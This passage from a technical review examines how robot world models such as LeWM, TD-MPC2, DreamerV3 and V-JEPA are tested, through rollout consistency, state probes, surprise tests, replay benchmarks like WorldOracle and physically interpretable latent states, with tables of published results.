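LRC therefore has to be paired with state decoding, which uses probes for the physical quantities that matter. Cheung and He (2026) combined the two kinds of test in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained a decoder to recover the physical state from encodings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predictor's output. Subtracting the decoder's error on real encodings from its error on predictions gives the error the predictor added.

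On a cube-moving task, Cheung and He found that LeWM's predictor added almost nothing to the decoder's error. The decoder's squared error, as a share of the state's variance, was 0.2442 on real encodings and 0.2449 on predictions, so about a quarter of the variance was already missing before the predictor ran. They point out that their method is of little use for judging the predictor in such a case, because the decoder's error is so much larger than any other.

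Replacing each recorded action with one from a different moment multiplied the prediction error by 29 on Push-T, the block-pushing task, but by only 2.1 on the cube task. A model that ignores actions would show no increase, so the swap helps detect a latent state that contains only the background.

Decoding brings back the need for labels, so one practical approach is to decode the state in simulation or a motion-capture laboratory and use LRC to monitor the model in the field.

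### Three models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied both tests to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Besides CartPole, they used Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a hinged pole, and Reacher, in which a two-joint arm reaches out to touch a target. They trained each model separately on camera images and on the simulator's true state, including velocities, with four training runs per combination. LeWM had no version for state inputs, so they wrote one.

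Each task had 1,000 recorded test episodes of 100 steps with random actions, and one rollout started at the beginning of each episode. DreamerV3 predicts probabilistically, so its prediction was the average of 500 rollouts. The comparison included two reference predictors: persistence, which predicts that the starting state never changes, and a small supervised network trained to predict the next true state.

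Accuracy fell with the horizon for both kinds of input, but it fell faster for images, where it approached that of the persistence baseline. Probe results suggested that speed was one reason. Probe errors for positions and angles were mostly between 0% and 7% of a control probe's error when trained on shuffled labels, while those for velocities ranged from 3% to 22%. Models trained on states had clearly lower velocity errors. On CartPole, the errors were largest when the cart or pole moved fast, which is also when an error in speed harms a rollout most.

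The choice of test data probably favored LeWM. Half of its 2,000 training episodes came from a random policy like the one that produced the test episodes, and the other half came from a trained TD-MPC2 controller. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on data they collected while improving at the task, which may have included fewer random movements. This difference cannot fully explain their low scores on images, because both did well on the same episodes when given states.

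### High reward with poor rollouts, and the reverse

The CartPole results show how loosely rollout accuracy and reward are connected:

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
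| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

After 30 steps, rollouts from the TD-MPC2 model in the fourth row are hardly more accurate than predicting the average latent state, but the model earns almost as much reward as the version trained on true states. This is possible because TD-MPC2 uses its value network to estimate returns beyond the planning horizon.

LeWM shows the opposite pattern, as its ordinary version, which receives three images, has an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps but a reward of only 151. It has no policy or value network that could compensate for errors in the rollout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also note that swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so 10 accurate steps are not enough.

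Percentages near 100 also make large differences in error look small. At 30 steps, the LeWM model with one image and velocities leaves 5.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on states. By the formula used earlier for probes, the typical error is about 24% of a standard deviation for the first model and 3% for the second.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on the task's reward for up to a million steps, whereas LeWM trained on 200,000 recorded steps without any reward, so differences in the rewards they earned can't be attributed to model family alone. For planning, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced LeWM's usual latent distance with a decoded physical distance to the goal, which worked better. Measuring distance in latent space therefore doesn't alone explain LeWM's low reward from images.

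Their abstract states that none of the models studied solves its task by faithfully modeling the dynamics. This is too strong for LeWM trained on CartPole's true state. Its LRC is 99.9% at 30 steps, its velocity error is 0.7% of the control's, and they report that it solves the task. Read strictly, the definition requires exact agreement everywhere, but no trained network would meet that standard. The claim is much more accurate for the models trained on images, which are the ones a robot with a camera would use.

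### Supplying the missing velocities

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images, to measure how much of the rollout error comes from inferring velocity from images. The models received velocities only for encoding and had to predict them during the rollout. Each cell below gives the LRC at 10 steps, followed by the velocity error as a percentage of the shuffled-label control.

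| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Images and velocities | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | – | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and velocities | – | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

("Images" means three frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWM. DreamerV3 receives one at a time and has a recurrent memory.)

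Adding velocities raised TD-MPC2's LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, so the missing velocities account for much of its inaccuracy at this horizon, but its reward hardly changed. LeWM's reward rose only from 151 to 178. DreamerV3 got worse on both measures, possibly because it had the velocities when it encoded an image but not when it predicted from memory alone.

The fourth row shows that LRC can be high even when a model lacks velocity information. LeWM gets a single image, which doesn't show how fast the pole is turning, and the probe's velocity error is worse than the control's, yet LRC is 79.4%. Part of the reason may be that the test episodes start with velocities near zero, so predictions that treat the pole as at rest are almost right at first. Starting some rollouts in mid-swing would make the test harder.

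### Scrambling the state

Even with true velocities, models trained on images were still less accurate than those trained on states. Another possible cause is that an image is a complicated nonlinear function of the state. To test this without a camera, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through a fixed, invertible scrambling function and gave the models the five resulting numbers. The scrambled numbers contain the same information as the originals, and the cart and pole move as before.

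The scrambler had up to three layers. Each layer multiplied the five numbers by a fixed matrix, and between layers the scrambler shrank negative values to a fifth of their size, so one layer was linear and two or more were nonlinear. LeWM solved the task with the original state and with one layer, but failed with two or three. LRC and reward declined together as the number of layers increased. The error in decoded positions rose from about 0.5% of the control's error with one layer to more than 1.5% with two.

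In these failures, the training objective did not lead to a latent state from which a probe could recover the physical state well, even though the necessary information was available. Identifiability theory gives some reason to expect such failures, because CartPole's dynamics are deterministic. The experiment used only one random scrambler for each number of layers, so the exact number of layers at which recovery fails might differ with another scrambler.

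### Why a lower prediction error may not improve control

Developers often choose between versions of a model by their average prediction error on held-out recordings. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that average error is the wrong quantity because a planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. An error that makes a bad plan look good therefore steers the search toward that plan.

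Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u, such as the final distance from the goal, and let D̂(u) be the cost the model predicts. The planner chooses û, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, although u* would really have been best. If the predicted cost of every candidate is within g of its true cost, then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted cost of any candidate. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one, where g is the largest error over all candidates, including pushes that nobody recorded.

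Suppose the planner compares two pushes. A gentle push leaves the puck 2 centimetres from the mark and a hard one leaves it 30 centimetres away. The model predicts 3 centimetres for the gentle push and 1 for the hard push, so the planner chooses the hard push, and the puck ends up 28 centimetres farther from the mark than it would have with the gentle one. You et al. call a bad plan a "hole" when the model underestimates how bad it is. If the recordings contain only gentle pushes, the average error on them doesn't reveal the hole. A model that overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres for every push has a large average error, but the planner still always chooses the right push.

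The average error on the recordings is useful while the planner stays close to the recorded situations. If no situation is more than 100 times as common among the planner's candidates as in the recordings, the average squared error on the candidates is at most 100 times the average squared error on the recordings. If the candidates include situations that never occur in the recordings, the error on the recordings gives no such bound.

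You and colleagues tested this on models like LeWM. Three training runs on Push-T had similar validation errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates of 84%, 78% and 92%. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. They also measured how well rollouts matched real trajectories in the situations that the planner's candidates reach. This is close to calculating LRC on the planner's actions instead of recorded ones, and the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. But choosing models by this score worked no better than choosing them by measured success, and You and colleagues acknowledge that three runs per condition are too few to establish the differences.

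Random variation in the planner weakens the evidence further. When Cheung and He repeatedly tested one LeWM model on Push-T, changing only the planner's random seed, success ranged from 84% to 96%. On the cube task, it ranged from 58% to 84%. A spread from 78% to 92% between three training runs could therefore be partly noise, which would also bring the correlation with validation error closer to zero.

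Cheung and He controlled for this by using the same planner seeds throughout and averaging over three training runs. They continued training a released LeWM model on Push-T for five epochs:

| Additional epochs | One-step error (share of variance) | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7% |
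| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% |

The first epoch improved both error and success. After that, the error kept falling while success stayed flat, and the correlation between them across the 15 later checkpoints was −0.010. Success still had room to rise when the block started in a part of the workspace that the training data covered thinly, but it went from 80.0% at first to 89.2% after one epoch and 87.5% after five. On the Two-Room navigation task, further training cut the error by 93% without a measurable change in success.

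These results suggest that a large reduction in prediction error can improve planning, but that a difference of a few percent between two already accurate models is a poor reason to prefer one. Cheung and He measured error over only one step, and they say that testing whole rollouts would settle how far their result extends. The mismatch between prediction accuracy and planning performance is not unique to latent models. Cheung and He trace it to Lambert and colleagues, who called it objective mismatch in 2020.

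Even an accurate rollout can lead to a bad plan if the planner's cost function is misleading. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) points out that a short distance between two latent states doesn't mean the robot can get from one to the other in the time available. In Two-Room, for example, the dot may be just across the wall from its goal but still have to go around through the door.

### Physics in the policy and value networks

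TD-MPC2 can control a cart and pole despite its poor rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on one task may permit shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks contain predictive knowledge that the explicit predictor lacks. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) illustrates the first possibility. In its experiment, a policy received observations of a cart and pole only occasionally, and a model filled in the missing ones. The policy swung up the pole even though training rewarded the model only for helping the policy, whether or not its predictions were realistic.

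The second possibility has theoretical support. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can calculate an approximate model of the environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. Their method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For instance, one could ask it to make a push succeed either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, and then vary the threshold. The threshold at which the agent switches goals shows the probability of success implied by its choices.

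If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error of the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate next state does not need such a model, and the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

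*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) extracts dynamics from Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation. The paper's method, P-learning, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the equation holds. In a maze with one goal, a Q-value shows how far the next position is from the goal, but several positions can be equally far away. Q-values for more goals narrow down the position.

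Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on Reacher to bring its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values had a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the dynamics extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside the extracted model was nearly optimal at reaching target joint velocities, a goal that was not part of the original rewards. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed one feature at a time in scenes from the game Crafter and recorded the effect on an agent's value estimate. They conclude that the agent's value function had formed a world model, although a change in the estimate directly shows only that the feature affects expected reward.

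None of these results shows that the CartPole controllers contain accurate physics. Richens and colleagues assume a finite, fully observed environment and an agent with many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory beyond full observation. Letcher and colleagues' theory also excludes partial observation, and for continuous worlds it generally requires many goals, whereas each CartPole controller learned one task. A developer could first run TD-MPC2's policy network without the planner. If the network still earned nearly the full reward, the explicit predictor would not be necessary for good control.

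If the physics is in those networks, a low LRC proves that the predictor is wrong, but not that the robot's controller lacks the physics. A developer who used the predictor to check a planned movement for danger would still be relying on wrong forecasts. The developer could extract a model and use that instead, but it would need the same tests as any other learned model. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem proves that a model can be recovered from the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

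The guarantee is weakest for rare events. Suppose an object slips from the gripper with probability 0.001. With the same n and δ as before, the bound on the error is about 0.006, six times that probability. An extracted model could therefore meet the bound and still assign the slip zero probability.

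## Testing predictions against observable outcomes

Developers can also judge a world model by outcomes that a camera records, such as whether a gripper picked up a piece of fruit. They can check whether impossible events raise the model's prediction error, whether its forecast of a recorded movement matches the recording, and whether robot policies succeed as often in the model as on the real robot.

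### Surprise tests

Developmental psychologists show infants pairs of nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at that scene, psychologists conclude that the infants expected the ball to reappear.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They call the model's prediction error its surprise and compare it between the two videos of a pair:

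1. Encode the first few frames and have the predictor compute the latent states of the frames that follow.
2. Encode the frames that really follow. The surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and encoded latent states.
3. Move two frames forward and repeat until the video ends, then average the results.
4. Do the same for the other video. The model gets the pair right if the impossible video has the higher average.

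V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes with three types of violation. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers ten types, and 62% on InfLevel, which consists of real footage. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

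The averages conceal large differences between types of event. The next table compares a smaller version of V-JEPA with untrained copies of the network.

| Principle violated | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects don't vanish | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects don't vanish | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
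| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collisions or solidity, the principle that objects cannot pass through each other. V-JEPA also failed InfLevel's solidity and gravity tests, but those depend on an introductory clip that its short memory cannot hold. The collision result is more worrying for robotics, because a finger pushing a puck is a collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model's frame rate was too low, or that its training videos contained few interactions between objects. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, makes a similar suggestion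 in its title.

### Separating impossible events from unusual images

Prediction error rises whenever an event is hard to predict, whether or not it is physically possible. For example, an object entering the frame is ordinary, but it causes a spike in V-JEPA's prediction error. A cluttered scene can also have higher error throughout than a simple one.

In the IntPhys videos that test whether objects vanish, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Within each group, the standard deviation across videos was 0.012 to 0.016, so the impossible event changed surprise less than ordinary differences between scenes did.

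Matched pairs remove most of this variation. The two videos in an IntPhys pair are identical pixel for pixel except for the event under test, so any difference in the model's surprise must come from that event or its consequences. Matching is harder in other benchmarks, so an untrained network is a useful second control. On GRASP's support test, untrained networks scored 58%, which suggests that something other than physics indicated the correct answer.

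A working robot sees only one version of events, so it has no matched pair to compare. For single videos, Garrido and colleagues found that the highest surprise in the video worked better than the average. On IntPhys, they also calculated the surprise at each moment using several lengths of preceding video and kept the lowest value, which filters out spikes such as the one caused by an object entering the scene.

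Maes and colleagues used a different control to test LeWM, altering recorded episodes from Two-Room, Push-T and the cube-moving task in two ways. In one version, an object suddenly changed color, and in the other, one or more objects jumped to random positions. The jump raised surprise significantly in all three tasks, while the color change had a smaller effect that was not significant. They conclude that LeWM is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

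The jump may cause more surprise than the color change only because the encoder keeps more information about position than about color. Probes recover position very accurately from LeWM's latent state, and a jump changes position by a large amount. If the latent state barely encodes color, a color change cannot cause much surprise. Color is also an odd choice for a purely visual control, because Garrido and colleagues count a spontaneous change of color as a violation of physics. A better control would be a physically possible event that changes the latent state as much as the jump does, such as an unusually fast push.

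Surprise tests have mostly used gross violations of physics, which a model could detect even if its estimate of a puck's drag were off by half. A finer test would render the same glide with several stopping points and compare the model's surprise for each. If the puck should glide 20 centimetres but surprise is lowest for the video in which it glides 24, the model underestimates drag. This test would still fail if the encoder left the puck out of its representation.

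### Replaying real robot recordings

In a replay test, the model receives the first image of a real recording and the robot's recorded actions, and generates a video of what follows. The test resembles latent rollout consistency (LRC), but it compares images or visible outcomes from the generated video and the recording, so the model's encoder doesn't affect the score.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) presents the most thorough test of this kind so far. It contains 335 recordings, almost ten hours in total, from two types of two-armed robot and from human hands. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row. In the recordings where people operate the robots, about 40% of the attempts fail. The test includes these failures because a model trained mostly on successes may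 learn to show success whatever the robot does.

Duan and colleagues tested seven video-generating models. For each attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote short statements about the last frame of the real recording, such as that a certain towel hangs over the rod, and then checked whether they held in the model's version. The outcome score is the percentage that held. The spatial alignment score measures whether the arms and objects are in the right place. To calculate it, the researchers search the predicted image for the patches that show each arm or object in the real one. A typical displacement of up to 30 pixels receives full marks, while one of 150 pixels or more scores zero.

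The next table gives the results for AgiBot G2, the robot with the most suitable training data. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, first 30 s | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
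| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

(Duan and colleagues tested the other two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, only on human hands.)

Every model got worse over the full two minutes, but at different rates. For the first minute, Cosmos 3 had the highest average of the four weaker models across these two scores and a third for image quality around the arms and objects. By 70 seconds, IRASim had overtaken it, so a developer who compared the two only on short clips would pick the one that deteriorates faster.

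GE-Sim 2.0's lead may come from receiving actions as a map that marks the gripper's pose in the image. But its developers had also pretrained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. On the other robot, it led the next best model by only 6.8 points in the combined score, down from 19.9.

### Accurate arms, inaccurate objects

Duan and colleagues found higher alignment scores for the robot's arms than for the objects they handle, across every model, robot and source of actions tested. Cosmos 3's alignment of 67.4 is the average of 89.4 for the arms and 45.4 for the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 for the arms and 29.1 for the objects.

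One would expect a gap if the models had learned how a robot moves but not how contact affects objects. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the fruit's motion depends on friction, grip and weight. *WorldOracle* includes an example in which the real gripper misses the fruit but the model's video shows the gripper lifting it.

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, however. Alignment also depends on how many image patches match, so a small object can score badly even if the model draws it perfectly. Under *WorldOracle*'s formula, an object that covers only four patches cannot score more than 8. In one of the benchmark's own checks, the main camera view had an image-quality score of 100, so it seems to have been an exact copy of the recording, yet its alignment was only 69.9. Dividing each object's score by the score of a perfect copy would give a fairer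 comparison with the arms.

The outcome score does not have this problem, and it also detects predictions with the right arm movement but the wrong result. In one drawer episode, a model's alignment was 80.8 but its outcome score was zero, because its prediction left the drawer open when the robot had closed it. In a towel episode, by contrast, a model showed the right towel in the gripper, but alignment was only 9.7 because the arm and towel had taken a different path than in the real episode.

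When shown the real frames, GPT-5.5 as judge accepted all the statements it had written, and human annotators also checked them. To test all the *WorldOracle* scores, 119 people compared pairs of predicted videos with the real recording, and their preferences agreed with the scores in 88% to 93% of cases. GPT-5.5 did less well on a harder test, in which Duan and colleagues replaced 40 final frames with the final frame of the preceding attempt, when the event in question had not yet happened. The outcome score fell by 68% on average, but a strict judge should have brought it close to zero.

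An outcome score of around 50 is difficult to interpret because GPT-5.5 checks every object whose state is clearly visible, and most of these objects stay where they are in any single attempt. A useful baseline would be a video in which nothing moves, like the persistence baseline for latent rollouts. A model that scored no higher than this baseline would have learned little about manipulation.

### What a failed replay can mean

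A predicted video may differ from the recording even when the model has the physics right. The first image may not show how slippery a fruit is or how much a drawer sticks, and the models in *WorldOracle* receive no images after the first. Even a perfect model could then only predict a range of outcomes. The recording is also just one of several possible results, since a fruit at the edge of the gripper may slip on one attempt and hold on the next. Developers could measure this variation by repeating the same actions on the real robot and scoring one recording against another, which would also show the best score a model can be expected to reach.

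Image quality is a poor substitute for a replay test. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used a simulator in place of a real robot and compared a model called WorldSync with six others. In selected examples, videos from three of the others passed every visual check, yet the arm strayed 2.7 to 10 times as far from the commanded path as it did in WorldSync's videos. One of these three models, DreamDojo, had higher image quality than WorldSync.

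Replay also covers only the actions in the recordings, so it can miss bad plans that the model rates as good. *WorldOracle* partly addresses this with 60 recordings of a robot controlled by a trained policy, which hesitates and corrects itself in ways that human operators don't. IRASim had the highest outcome score on these recordings, 62.2 against 57.0 for GE-Sim 2.0, but each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

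### Running policies inside the model

A robot policy turns camera images into actions, so it can run entirely inside a world model that generates realistic images. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. Developers want this because tests on a real robot are slow and someone has to put every object back after each trial.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) checked whether such tests can be trusted by running the same policies in a world model and on a real two-armed robot. They trained a separate model for each task on about 600 recorded episodes, which one person can collect in six hours. The four tasks in the comparison were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping small pieces into a tray. They ran each policy,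 including versions saved during training, from the same 20 starting arrangements per task in the model and on the robot.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task. Policies tended to score slightly higher in the model on all tasks except block pushing. Wang and colleagues conclude that if one policy does much better than another in the model, it will probably do better in reality too.

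The qualification "much better" matters because 20 trials give only a rough estimate. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Including half-trained policies also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because it's easy to tell a policy that nearly always fails from one that nearly always succeeds. Developers usually have to choose between two good policies, which is harder. The starting arrangements also came from the same distribution as the model's training data, so the results may not carry over to new objects or a different table.

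Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated its policies in a simulator based on the video generator Veo. Wang and colleagues describe the simulator as a way to assess safety as well as performance, including in situations unlike the training data. They note that it is closed-source, which makes it difficult for other laboratories to repeat the evaluation. A high correlation on ordinary tasks would be weak evidence that the simulator can assess safety, because the model has the fewest recordings of dangerous situations.

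### Why a correct ranking doesn't prove correct physics

Suppose three policies try to push a puck onto a mark, and the robot's finger reaches the puck in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts. A world model predicts the finger's motion correctly but shows every touched puck stopping on the mark, so its predicted success rates are also 90%, 60% and 30%. Only half of the touched pucks actually stop there, so the true rates are 45%, 30% and 15%. The predicted and true rates have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the model omits drag and overestimates every policy's success rate by a factor of two.

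The error becomes visible when policies differ in how they handle the puck. Suppose the mark is 20 centimetres away and the drag is 1 per second. A policy that releases the puck at 20 centimetres per second hits the mark, while one that releases it at 40 centimetres per second overshoots by 20 centimetres, but the model rates them equally. *WorldOracle* shows that current video models draw arms much better than objects, so this error is a practical concern.

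Developers can make the test more informative by including policies that move the arm in nearly the same way but differ in force, speed or point of contact. They should also compare predicted and real success rates directly, because correlation does not detect a constant bias. *GigaWorld-1*, a project to design world models for policy evaluation, found that following actions consistently over long rollouts matters more than producing realistic images over short ones.

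Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse test, in which they trained policies on demonstrations that a person produced by steering the robot inside the model, then ran those policies on real and simulated tasks. One type of policy, Diffusion Policy, averaged 87.9% with demonstrations from the model and 90.3% with real ones. Another, π0.5, averaged 73.1% and 88.8%. This is better evidence about contact than a ranking, because a policy that learned to push a block with badly wrong physics would often fail on a real block. But a policy that watches the block and corrects its push can tolerate moderate errors, and each real result comes from only 10 trials.

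### When the picture misrepresents the latent state

If the model predicts in a latent space, all these video comparisons also depend on the decoder that turns each latent state into an image. The image may contain more or less information than the latent state.

The generative decoder in Wang and colleagues' model turns random noise into a sharp image that fits the latent state. Because it is trained to produce images that look like those in the recordings, it has to fill in whatever the latent state leaves open. Suppose the latent state encodes the positions of gripper and fruit too coarsely to determine whether the gripper holds the fruit. If most recordings with the gripper in that position show a successful grasp, the decoder will usually draw one, even though the latent dynamics model never predicted that outcome. When a video shows a missed grasp as a success, the error could therefore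 come from either network, and the developer can't tell from the video alone which one to retrain.

A decoder can also leave out detail that the latent state contains. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder after LeWM was finished to visualize its rollouts. In the cube-moving task, the images showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve the angle of the gripper. They interpret this as a limit of the latent state, but the decoder may be the cause. When a decoder is trained to minimize average pixel error, leaving out a small detail hardly changes the error. A detail of 16 pixels, for example, makes up only 0.1% of a 128 × 128 image. LeWM's planner never uses the decoder, so a blurred gripper in the image need not affect the robot.

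A developer can narrow down the cause with further comparisons. Encoding a real image and decoding it without a rollout shows which errors occur without the predictor. If the decoder is generative, decoding the same latent state several times with different noise can reveal details the decoder makes up, because those may change between images. A detail that stays the same could still be made up by the decoder, so the developer should also encode and decode two real scenes that differ only in that detail, such as a fruit in the gripper and the same fruit just below it. If the decoded images are identical, a probe trained on the latent states of such pairs can help determine whether the encoder or the decoder lost the difference.

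## Building physical variables into the latent state

Developers can decide during training what some of the numbers in the latent state mean, instead of searching an unlabelled state for physics afterwards. If one number is a puck's position in centimetres, they can check it with a ruler and don't need a probe. But they have to know in advance which quantities matter and have measurements of them. In the stricter versions of this approach, they also have to write down the equations of motion.

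### Rough labels and known equations

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, set two conditions for their model, PIWM. Some of its latent numbers must correspond to physical variables, and these numbers must change over time as physical laws dictate. The version they recommend learns in three stages, each of which freezes the networks from the stage before:

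1. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce images, compresses each camera image. It rounds the result to entries from a learned list of 512 codes, which filters out some visual noise.
2. A second encoder turns the compressed image into physical variables such as position and angle. Training pulls its output toward rough labels.
3. A dynamics model predicts the next physical state. Its equations are fixed, and training adjusts only unknown parameters such as mass or friction.

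The rough labels stand in for readings from sensors like GPS, which give a range instead of an exact value. Each label consists of 50 samples from an interval whose width is a fraction δ of the variable's full range, and the training loss uses their average. In an arena 100 centimetres wide, a δ of 10% means an interval 10 centimetres wide, whose centre can be up to 5 centimetres from the true position.

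For a gliding puck filmed every tenth of a second, the dynamics model might be

p₃ = p₂ + (1 − 0.1γ)·(p₂ − p₁),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are successive positions and γ is the drag. The difference between two positions supplies the speed, so γ is the only number to learn. If the positions are 10, 12 and 13.8 centimetres, γ is 1 per second. An error of 1 millimetre in the last position would change the estimate to 0.5, so training has to average over many glides. Afterwards, a developer can compare the learned γ with a measured one.

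PIWM learns one value of each parameter for the whole dataset, so it suits a robot with an unknown but constant mass better than an arena of pucks with different drags.

### What PIWM recovered

Mao and colleagues tested PIWM on CartPole, on a spacecraft-landing game called Lunar Lander, and on Donkey Car, a platform for small self-driving race cars. They collected 60,000 trajectories for each. They also compared the two-stage encoder with a single encoder that learns images and physics together, and compared rounded codes with continuous ones. The table gives the squared error of the encoded state for δ = 0, 5% and 10%.

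| Encoder | Donkey Car | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, continuous | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.21 |
| One stage, rounded | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Two stages, continuous | 0.11 / 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.11 / 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Two stages, rounded | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.09 / 0.12 |

The two-stage encoder with rounded codes had the lowest error in every column of the table except Lunar Lander at 5%, but the table reports error against the average of the rough labels, which equals the true value only when δ is 0. On Donkey Car, this encoder also gave the most accurate and stable 30-step forecasts among the two-stage methods, while the errors of purely data-driven predictors grew quickly.

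The errors in the labels were also less harmful than those in real labels. Mao and colleagues made the labels by adding random shifts to the simulator's true values. If each frame gets its own shift, the errors average out during training. A camera mounted 2 centimetres off center would produce the same error in every frame, and the model would learn it.

Mao and colleagues report that the learned parameters came close to the true ones in all three environments. Their results support this only for CartPole and Lunar Lander, because the Donkey Car equations are a simplified bicycle model with no known true parameters to compare with the learned ones.

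### Four principles and their tests

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, proposed a more general definition. A model is physically interpretable if some map v turns its latent state z into the physical state, and

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)),

where dyn is the learned dynamics and dyn_phys the true one. This resembles the equation for faithfulness, with the map running from latent to physical state. It is looser than PIWM's requirement, because a latent state wound into a spiral also qualifies if v can unwind it.

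They recommend four design principles and tested each on CartPole and Lunar Lander:

| Principle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the latent state by function | Separate encoders for image features and physical variables | Lower forecast error, especially far ahead |
| Make the latent state change when the physics does, and only then | Shift the lander or cart and require a matching latent shift | Lower error on Lunar Lander, less effect on CartPole |
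| Use every available kind of label | Estimate velocity from labelled positions and angles | Lower error at all horizons |
| Generate the image in separate parts | Three small decoders instead of one | Fewer parameters, worse images |

The tests support the first three principles on two simple simulated tasks. The fourth is meant to make formal verification easier, but Peper and colleagues measured only decoder size and image quality. On CartPole, the parameter count fell by 28% and the image error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. On Lunar Lander, the decoders shrank by 78%, but structural similarity to the real image, which is 1 for a perfect copy, fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Whether smaller decoders make a proof feasible is still untested.

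### Adding physical targets to a JEPA model

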